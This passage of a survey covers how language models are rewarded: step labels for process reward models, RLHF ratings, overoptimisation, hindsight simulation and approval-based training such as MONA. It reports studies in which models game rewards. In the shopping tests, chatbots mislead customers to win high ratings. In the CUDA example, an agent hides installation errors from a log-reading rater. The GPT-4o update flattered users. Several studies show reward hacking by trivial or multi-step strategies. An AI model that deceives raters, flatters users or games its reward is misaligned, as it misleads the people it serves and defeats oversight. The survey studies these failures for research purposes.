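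Writing more continuations doesn't solve the problem. With 32, the correct step would get a hard label of 0 less than 0.1% of the time. But a wrong step that the model repairs in only 5% of its continuations would get a hard label of 1 in 81% of cases, up from 34% with eight continuations. Soft labels become more precise, but they settle at 0.2 for the correct step and about 0.75 for the slip.

The procedure also needs a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reduces this with a binary search for the error. It runs continuations from the middle of the solution. If any succeeds, it searches the second half, and if none does, it searches the first. A 16-step solution then takes about 32 continuations instead of 128. But if a continuation corrects an error in the first half and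 succeeds, the search moves to the second half and misses that error.

### Comparing people, judges and continuations

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared labels from continuations with labels from people and from a language-model judge. They labelled 860,000 model-written solutions twice, once with eight continuations per step and once with a 72-billion-parameter model judging each step. They also trained PRMs on PRM800K and on Math-Shepherd's published labels.

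They tested the PRMs with best-of-8 selection, which measures how often the chosen solution has the right final answer, and with ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the PRM has to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the accuracy on flawed solutions and b is the accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
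|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels scored highest on ProcessBench with the fewest training examples, but it did worse at best-of-8 selection than the PRMs trained on either set of labels for the 860,000 solutions. None of the four PRMs beat choosing the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

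Best-of-8 evaluation checks only the final answer, so a PRM isn't penalised for giving high scores to flawed solutions with right answers. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error only 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. ProcessBench is therefore the better test of whether a PRM can recognise a correct step. It may slightly favour the PRM trained on human labels, because people labelled the benchmark too. The gap may also partly reflect differences in the training solutions, because the human-labelled dataset, PRM800K, contains different solutions from the other datasets.

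The comparison between continuations and the judge is cleaner because both methods were used to label the same solutions. The PRM trained on continuations did better on grade-school problems, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9 for the one trained on the judge's labels, but much worse on the hardest set, at 19.8 against 36.1. On that set, it classified only 54% of the correct solutions as correct, compared with 95% for the other PRM. This would be expected if the labelling model often fails to finish hard problems even from correct steps.

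Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the continuations identified the same step as the first error. This left about 40% of the data, and the resulting PRM did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger dataset built this way reached an F1 of 73.5. The reasoning model o1-mini reached 87.9 when it judged the same solutions directly.

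Requiring more than one success before marking a step as correct made the results worse. In the eight-continuation example, requiring two successes would reject the correct but hard step about half the time.

### Correcting for the labelling model's ability

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied where labels from continuations go wrong. They had four models label ProcessBench solutions and compared the results with the human labels. On questions that a model could rarely solve, it tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even when continuing from correct steps. The stronger Qwen models tended to place errors too late on questions they usually solved, because they corrected the early mistakes as they continued.

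Their method uses only questions that the labelling model solves fairly often. Close to a suspected error, it also divides the soft label by the model's success rate when it starts from the question alone:

corrected label = min(c / s, 1)

where c is the success rate after the step and s is the success rate from the start. If the model solves the hard competition problem 20% of the time from the start, a valid step that leaves its chances at 20% now gets a label of 1. If it always solves the boxes problem from the start, the slip still gets 0.75. The correct step therefore ranks above the slip, as it should. With a labelling model of only 1.5 billion parameters, Ding and colleagues raised the ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1.

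In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) use a similar ratio and mark a step as correct if the ratio is above 0.5. They chose this threshold by examining 1,000 steps that people had labelled. The threshold rejects some wrong steps that a model occasionally repairs, but the slip in the boxes problem would still pass.

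*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) deals with repaired mistakes more directly. It reports that hard labels from seven models matched human labels on only 61–67% of steps. Its first correction has a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being scored. Any continuation that does is counted as a failure. The six continuations that repaired the slip would then no longer count in its favour, except any that used the right product without mentioning the correction.

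With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose to 67–69%, so nearly a third of the labels were still wrong by that standard. The second correction is meant to fix the labels of correct steps whose continuations fail. After training a PRM, Xie and colleagues replace any label that differs greatly from the PRM's score, then train again. ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 without corrections to 44.3 with the first and 57.4 with both. The second correction relies on large disagreements usually coming from bad labels, so it could also reinforce the PRM's mistakes.

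### Scores with a measure of reliability

Even if a model repairs the slip exactly 75% of the time, eight continuations would produce five or fewer successes about a third of the time. Ordinary training on soft labels treats the observed share of successes as the exact target. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead train a PRM to predict the probability of each possible number of successes.

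For each step, their PRM gives an estimated chance of success, μ, and a concentration, κ, which describes how sure it is. The two define a beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a probability, with standard deviation

√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

When μ is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.19 if κ is 4 and 0.07 if κ is 40. Training pushes the PRM to give the observed count a high probability, so it penalizes confident errors heavily.

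Li and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on maths problems with images. In best-of-16 selection, penalising solutions with many uncertain steps gave average accuracies 1.29 to 3.37 points higher than a standard PRM, depending on the underlying model. They also used the uncertainty to stop generating solutions once one was clearly ahead, which saved up to a third of the tokens. The method helps with sampling noise, but not when a PRM confidently and correctly predicts that a model will usually recover from a wrong step.

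### Labels without continuations

In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) avoid most of this computation by measuring how a step changes the probability that a model gives to the right answer. A step's score is the change in the log probability of the right answer minus the average change for several wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, its score is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. In their test, this method took 84% less time than running eight continuations per step and produced better PRMs. It still requires a known answer, and it measures progress towards that answer, so a correct step that only restates the question scores close to zero.

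*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) does without known answers as well. The method inserts a plus sign after every step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the suspected step. A language model then assigns a probability to each sign, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities measures how plausible it is that the error is at that step. The method scores several solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and trains a PRM to pick error locations with high scores.

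Without a correction, the joint score could be very high when every solution's supposed first error was at the same step, wherever the real errors were. With the correction, the PRM was up to 15 points more accurate at finding first errors than the same language model judging each solution separately. In best-of-8 selection, it did about as well as PRMs trained on human labels. But all its information about correctness comes from the language model, so it may learn that model's mistakes.

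### Rewarding progress

The methods above mostly try to make scores reflect correctness more closely. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that correctness is the wrong target for finding right answers, because a model may need trivial or even mistaken steps to reach a solution. They propose rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success.

Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success, and a new step lowers it to 55%. Another has a 30% chance, and a new step raises it to 50%. A search that keeps only the one with the higher current chance will keep the first, even though its latest step did harm. Adding the latest change to the current chance gives the first a score of 0.50 and the second 0.70, so the search keeps the second instead.

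For training, Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover. The effective reward for step a after partial solution s is

Qπ(s, a) + α × Aμ(s, a)

Qπ is the chance that π, the model in training, will succeed after the step. Aμ, the step's advantage under the prover μ, is how much the step changes the prover's chance of success, and α sets its weight. Each step gets credit only for its own progress. If it also got credit for the progress of later steps, the total would be the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step, and the average update would again reward only the outcome.

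The prover has to differ from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning from final answers already reinforces steps according to the model's own advantages, so adding those advantages again changes only the size of the update. A very weak prover fails from almost every step and a very strong one succeeds from almost every step, so either way its advantage Aμ is close to zero.

One way to make a stronger prover is to give the original model K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose q is 0.10 after a bad step and 0.30 after a good one:

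| Attempts (K) | Prover's chance after the bad step | After the good step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models on competition maths. Provers with four attempts worked better for search than those with two or 32. They also proved, for an idealised form of training, that a prover helps more when it distinguishes strongly between the model's possible steps, as long as its ranking of those steps doesn't conflict too much with the model's own.

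A useful prover can be weaker than the model it helps. In search, a 27-billion-parameter model did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. Compared with training on outcomes alone, adding progress rewards raised accuracy by about 7 points and needed about one sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The trained model also solved some problems that the original had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

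These tests measured only final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning became sounder. If the prover usually repairs a particular kind of mistake, that mistake lowers the reward only slightly.

### Step scores as the training reward

*Math-Shepherd* reported early gains from reinforcement learning with step scores, which raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. But Setlur and colleagues wrote that automatically labelled process reward models (PRMs) had so far improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

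A PRM's errors also matter more in training than in selection. In best-of-8 selection, an undeserved high score matters only if one of the eight solutions happens to get one, whereas training makes such solutions more common. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a model for a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, the model learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. The prover could solve the problem from any rephrasing, so all of these steps scored highly, though a progress reward would have given them almost nothing.

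Gadetsky and colleagues found that a process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels was prone to rapid reward hacking when used as a training reward. Reward hacking still happened with their unsupervised PRM, but less often and usually less severely. One of their models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ended up 4% more accurate when trained with the unsupervised PRM than when trained on checked final answers.

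One response is to keep updating the PRM as the model changes. PRIME, a method covered in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), derives step scores from final-answer labels and updates the reward model on the policy's new solutions. Another is to replace the learned scores with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes this approach by checking whether each step of a structured program meets a declared specification. (A later section covers step rewards that deliberately don't depend on outcomes.)

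Palandye, Glick and Kaul (July 2026) compared step and outcome rewards in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, using programmatic checks for both. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school word problems. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. They tested accuracy on 1,319 questions and examined three of the models' reasoning on 45 of those questions.

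| Reward | Accuracy | Logically valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | Not reported |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 40% |

Rewarding steps alone gave the highest accuracy, nearly 10 points above rewarding the answer alone. However, the measurements don't support Palandye and colleagues' conclusion that it also improved the reasoning. Only 10 of the 45 solutions from the steps-only model were logically valid, compared with 18 from the answer-only model. The steps-only model's solutions were long and often contradicted themselves. On the same questions, its steps matched the reference less often than the answer-only model's did (64% against 77%), although it was rewarded for matching them.

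Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once, and they describe the accuracy gap as indicative. The test set is large enough that the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap, but another training run could have given a different result. The 10% mixture scored below the answer-only reward, while the 50% mixture scored above it. They suggest conflicting signals as the reason, but the pattern may also be variation between runs.

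The comparison is also weak evidence about PRMs, because the step reward came from worked solutions rather than a learned model. Those solutions gave the model being trained more information than the final answers did, so the gain may come from the extra information as much as from scoring each step. Most harder problems don't have a reference calculation for every step, and a model that found a different valid method would lose reward for using it.

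## Human ratings given before the consequences are known

Final-answer checks and most step scores need a known answer. The question of which television to buy doesn't have one, so developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a model on their choices. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters usually choose right after reading the responses, before anyone has acted on the advice.

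### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number for a response. Most developers train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the scores of two responses, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred if the gap is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Training minimises the average of −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected one), so if 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, A's score settles at about 1 above B's.

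The gap between the scores a reward model gives two responses reflects how consistently people prefer one of them, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. If 88% of raters prefer a friendlier tone, but only 73% notice that a response gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the reward model will learn a larger gap for tone than for the dose.

The language model is then trained to maximise the average of

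r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy and π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

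### A rating as a forecast

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three available has it. An honest chatbot says so, and the shopper buys nothing. Another chatbot falsely says that one of them is 8K, and the shopper buys it and gives the conversation five stars. The rating reflects how useful the shopper expects the television to be, based on what the chatbot wrote.

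Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing such a conversation. Let s be the state of the world, including the televisions' real features, and let z be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the shopper acts on z. Then

foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the shopper's own beliefs about s

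hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over a separate world model's predictions of s

The shopper's state of mind affects both values by determining what the shopper buys, but in the foresight value it also determines how well the purchase is expected to turn out. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, and the false description leaves the shopper 95% sure that the set is 8K. The foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 0 for the honest conversation. If the world model has the correct specifications, the hindsight value of the false description is −1.

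Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which a language model simulates what the user does next and the result, and the rater sees this before giving feedback. The simulation of the outcome doesn't use the conversation, so the chatbot can't increase its reward by making the simulation more optimistic.

They also derive a limit on the error caused by stopping the simulation after N steps. With a discount factor γ and rewards within a range of width W, the comparison between two policies is off by at most γᴺ⁺¹W / (1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and W is 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50.

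Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model are tolerable because the chatbot has no incentive to distort it. But a chatbot can exploit an error without causing it. If the world model always wrongly predicts that a brand is reliable, training will favour recommending that brand.

### Results with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each test, a customer had a requirement and chose one of three options or none. The chatbot had each option's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer, the rater and the world model. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,200 test cases.

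Utility was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

The main tests used "partial hindsight", which reveals only limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with customers' ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

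| Training method | Feedback | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. Because a purchase scores at least −1, an average of −0.71 implies that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. With simulated outcomes, utility was positive, but ratings were much lower than with immediate feedback. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurant and course advice.

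The world model didn't need to be very good. When the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, utility after PPO was still 0.12.

With partial hindsight, customers learn nothing about the options they didn't choose. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, which the customer bought. The customer learned that the racks were adjustable but not that they had paid $180 too much, so they had no reason to complain.

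### Results with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with Llama-3-8B chatbots trained with DPO. Ten people tried each chatbot in each of ten scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
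|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they did not show which chatbot had helped people more. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the first rating and utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

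The study covered only ten scenarios, and participants shopped to meet assigned requirements and read replies generated in advance. It is better evidence that people can be misled in this way than of how often they are misled in real shops.

In a separate check of the simulated rater, Llama-3.1-70B, 30 people compared two chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the model every time, but ten scenarios is a small sample. A rater that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

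Training only on shopping also affected performance on other tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback and was 58% after training on simulated outcomes. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, another benchmark, its average accuracy was 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training on simulated outcomes. There were smaller changes in the same direction on a test of sycophancy, which measured how far answers shifted with the user's stated preferences.

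The models were small and are now several generations old, so the results don't tell us how large the effect would be in a current one. The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, because finding out whether a television is 8K only requires looking it up in a table. Simulating the results of career advice would be much harder. (The next section covers the dispute over whether feedback should take outcomes into account at all.)

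### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a rater who waits for the result may not see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the agent sees everything but the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file.

Lang and colleagues model a rater who judges the agent by the average return of the event sequences that could have produced the log, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each sequence is. Let G(s) be the true return from a sequence of events s, and G_obs(s) the return as judged from its log. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs instead of G.

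The overestimation error is G_obs − G when this is positive and 0 otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation, in which the average overestimation error is higher and so is the return as judged by the rater.
- Overjustification, in which the average underestimation error is lower but so is the true return. The agent gives the rater a more accurate picture at the expense of the task.

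Their theorem compares a policy that is best only according to the rater with one that is best only in reality. The first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The first policy has a higher judged return and a lower true return than the second, so its judged return minus its true return is larger. That difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The first policy must therefore have higher overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or lower underestimation, which is overjustification, or both. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to mislead anyone.

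In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The drivers earn 1, a successful CUDA installation earns 10 more and a failed one loses 5. The agent can suppress error messages, which loses a further 1 if the installation fails. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have skipped CUDA or may have hidden a failure. Call the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure the rater's suspicion. The returns for two of the cases that Lang and colleagues tested are:

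| Chance of success | Suspicion | Agent's choice | True return | Return judged from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Skip CUDA | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 10% | 90% | Install and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Install and hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| 10% | 90% | Skip CUDA | 1.0 | −4.4 |

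In the first case, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. A visible failure gives a return of −4, but a hidden one looks like −2 on average to the rater, because the agent might have skipped CUDA instead. With these rewards, hiding errors looks better than logging them unless the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6 (about 83%).

In the second case, the agent should skip an installation that will probably fail. But the rater is so suspicious that it rates a log with no mention of CUDA below one that shows a failure, so the agent attempts the installation anyway, which is overjustification. Making the rater more suspicious therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a suspicious rater can also penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong.

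If designers know what the rater believes after seeing each log, they can account for those beliefs when they infer the reward. In four tests with a simulated rater, this correction led to the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. It failed in the first case above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so designers can't tell from the rater's choices whether those two ways of succeeding deserve different rewards.

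Hindsight would help if the user later tried to run CUDA and found it missing, but not if the failure never became visible, as with a broken backup that nobody needs to restore.

### What happens as optimisation continues

Even if raters saw everything, a reward model would still be imperfect because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much this matters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed too many measurements to pay for human ratings, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold standard" instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

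The small models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data, the gold score follows

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 responses. Choosing from more than that makes the chosen responses worse on average. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

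Random noise in the reward model doesn't easily explain the decline. Suppose the model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. As the score increases, the true reward then increases by half as much on average, and never falls. A decline requires a different kind of noise, or errors that get worse as optimisation continues, for instance because the responses become unlike those in the training comparisons.

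Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Methods like DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

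A September 2026 paper examines how much extra comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true reward can't rise above its starting average by more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Ignoring p and the constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. The formula also implies that designers should let the policy move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the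 number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew far more slowly than M or √M. A curve based on √(log M) fitted well, but log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models, so the exact growth rate is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The tests used no human raters, and they only selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

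### Which reward errors matter

Whether an error in the reward does any harm depends partly on which responses the model already tends to give. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by what they do to the true reward during training. In the simplest version of their model, training changes each response's logit (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

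probability of the response × (its reward − average reward)

so a common response that is slightly better than average can get a stronger push than a rare one that is excellent.

In one example from Shang and colleagues, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and many bad ones have −1. Suppose the model gives the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so the average reward is −0.62. Training pushes up each response by its probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best response and 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28, for the mediocre one. The model soon gives the mediocre response most of the time, and the best one becomes even rarer. The model can eventually recover, but Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

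Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward falls to −0.98, so the best response gets an upward push of about 0.020 and the mediocre one gets a slight downward push. The error helps, because the model being trained now moves straight to the best response.

| Reward error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
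| A bad response that is more common than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: can delay improvement |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the initial average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best response |
| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Harmless if it is rare enough |
| A mediocre response that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Can help |

The false claim of 8K resolution is a harmful error of the first kind, since raters score it above the honest answer. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare enough responses are harmless, but the required probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is safe to ignore in a short run may matter in a long one.

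Shang and colleagues' proofs assume a single prompt, a simple policy and exact updates, but they also trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. The usual test of a reward model is how often it scores the preferred response highest. They modified this test to not penalize mistakes when all the rejected responses scored below the language model's average. The modified test was usually better at predicting which reward model would lead to the most improvement, as judged by another reward model. But its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so knowing the types of error isn't yet enough to pick a good reward model reliably.

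In another experiment, each of a model's responses had to meet two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the model only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that met both taught it both. In other cases, half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

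Training on immediate reactions has also gone wrong in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

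*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes a passage from that statement in which OpenAI says it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models. OpenAI says that for this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This explanation fits what Liang and colleagues found, since a user can give a thumbs-up to encouragement for an impulsive plan long before finding out how the plan turns out. But it is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it includes no comparison with a version of the model trained with less weight on those ratings. Hindsight would also be harder to provide than in the shopping tests, where a buyer can quickly check whether a television is 8K. The effects of months of flattery may be hard to trace to any one reply.

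## Rewarding an overseer's approval instead of results

Showing raters a simulated outcome can protect them from advice that only sounds good. But an agent that acts over many steps may be able to influence the outcome its rater sees. Some researchers therefore want to base the reward on an overseer's judgment of how useful each action is likely to be, rather than on outcomes. The agent then learns to take actions the overseer approves of. The overseer could be a person, a model, or people working with models.

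### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, whereas a goal-directed agent would play the moves that win, even if nobody else could see why. An approval-directed agent's decisions are therefore limited by both its own ability and its overseer's.

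Rewarding approval leaves the overseer with much less to judge than specifying a goal would. The overseer only has to compare the actions available now, whereas designers giving a powerful agent a goal would have to specify how good any future it might bring about would be.

Suppose one of two boxes holds a diamond, and the agent's evidence makes box A 70% likely. An overseer with the same evidence, and at least as much time to think about it, will rate A higher, which is the right choice given what the agent knows. The overseer doesn't need to investigate until they learn where the diamond is. If it turns out to be in B, the agent doesn't lose reward for bad luck.

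The overseer needs to know everything relevant that the agent knows, but doesn't need to know more than that. Even this can be difficult. If the agent has seen a clue that points to box B and the overseer hasn't, the overseer will approve of choosing the wrong box.

The ratings also have to reflect how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and any other action a 0, the agent expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for taking a detour, so it drives across. If the ratings are instead 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for the detour and −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating for crossing is about −9, and the agent takes the detour.

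### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method developed at Google DeepMind and based on a similar idea. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training reinforces each action only for its immediate reward. The approval is far-sighted because the overseer considers how the action will help later.

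The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, the agent might disable a sensor in one step and exploit the missing reading in a later one. Each step may look harmless on its own, and an overseer may not understand the whole strategy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximise

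r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected value of [γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]

Purely myopic training keeps only r(sᵢ, aᵢ), which is the same as setting γ to 0. MONA adds an approval reward:

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees the value of each step.

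Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 describes what the agent has an incentive to control. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could do better by its objective if it controlled that thing directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this means that a path runs from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts for that action. The theorem compares the two kinds of training for action aᵢ in an episode that ends at step T:

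| Training | What the agent has an incentive to control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | All states and rewards from step i to step T |
| MONA | The state, immediate reward and approval at step i only |

In the paper's diagram, the action directly affects the state at step i. Later states and rewards still depend on the action, but they no longer count towards its objective. The proof follows directly because no path can run through a later state to a reward that counts.

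The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action sound useful. It also does not guarantee that the agent will avoid multi-step hacks. An agent could take the first step by accident, because that step happens to earn approval, and then exploit the opportunity. Finally, the theorem treats each action as a separate decision, but in practice a single network usually chooses all of them, so training on one step could change behaviour on another.

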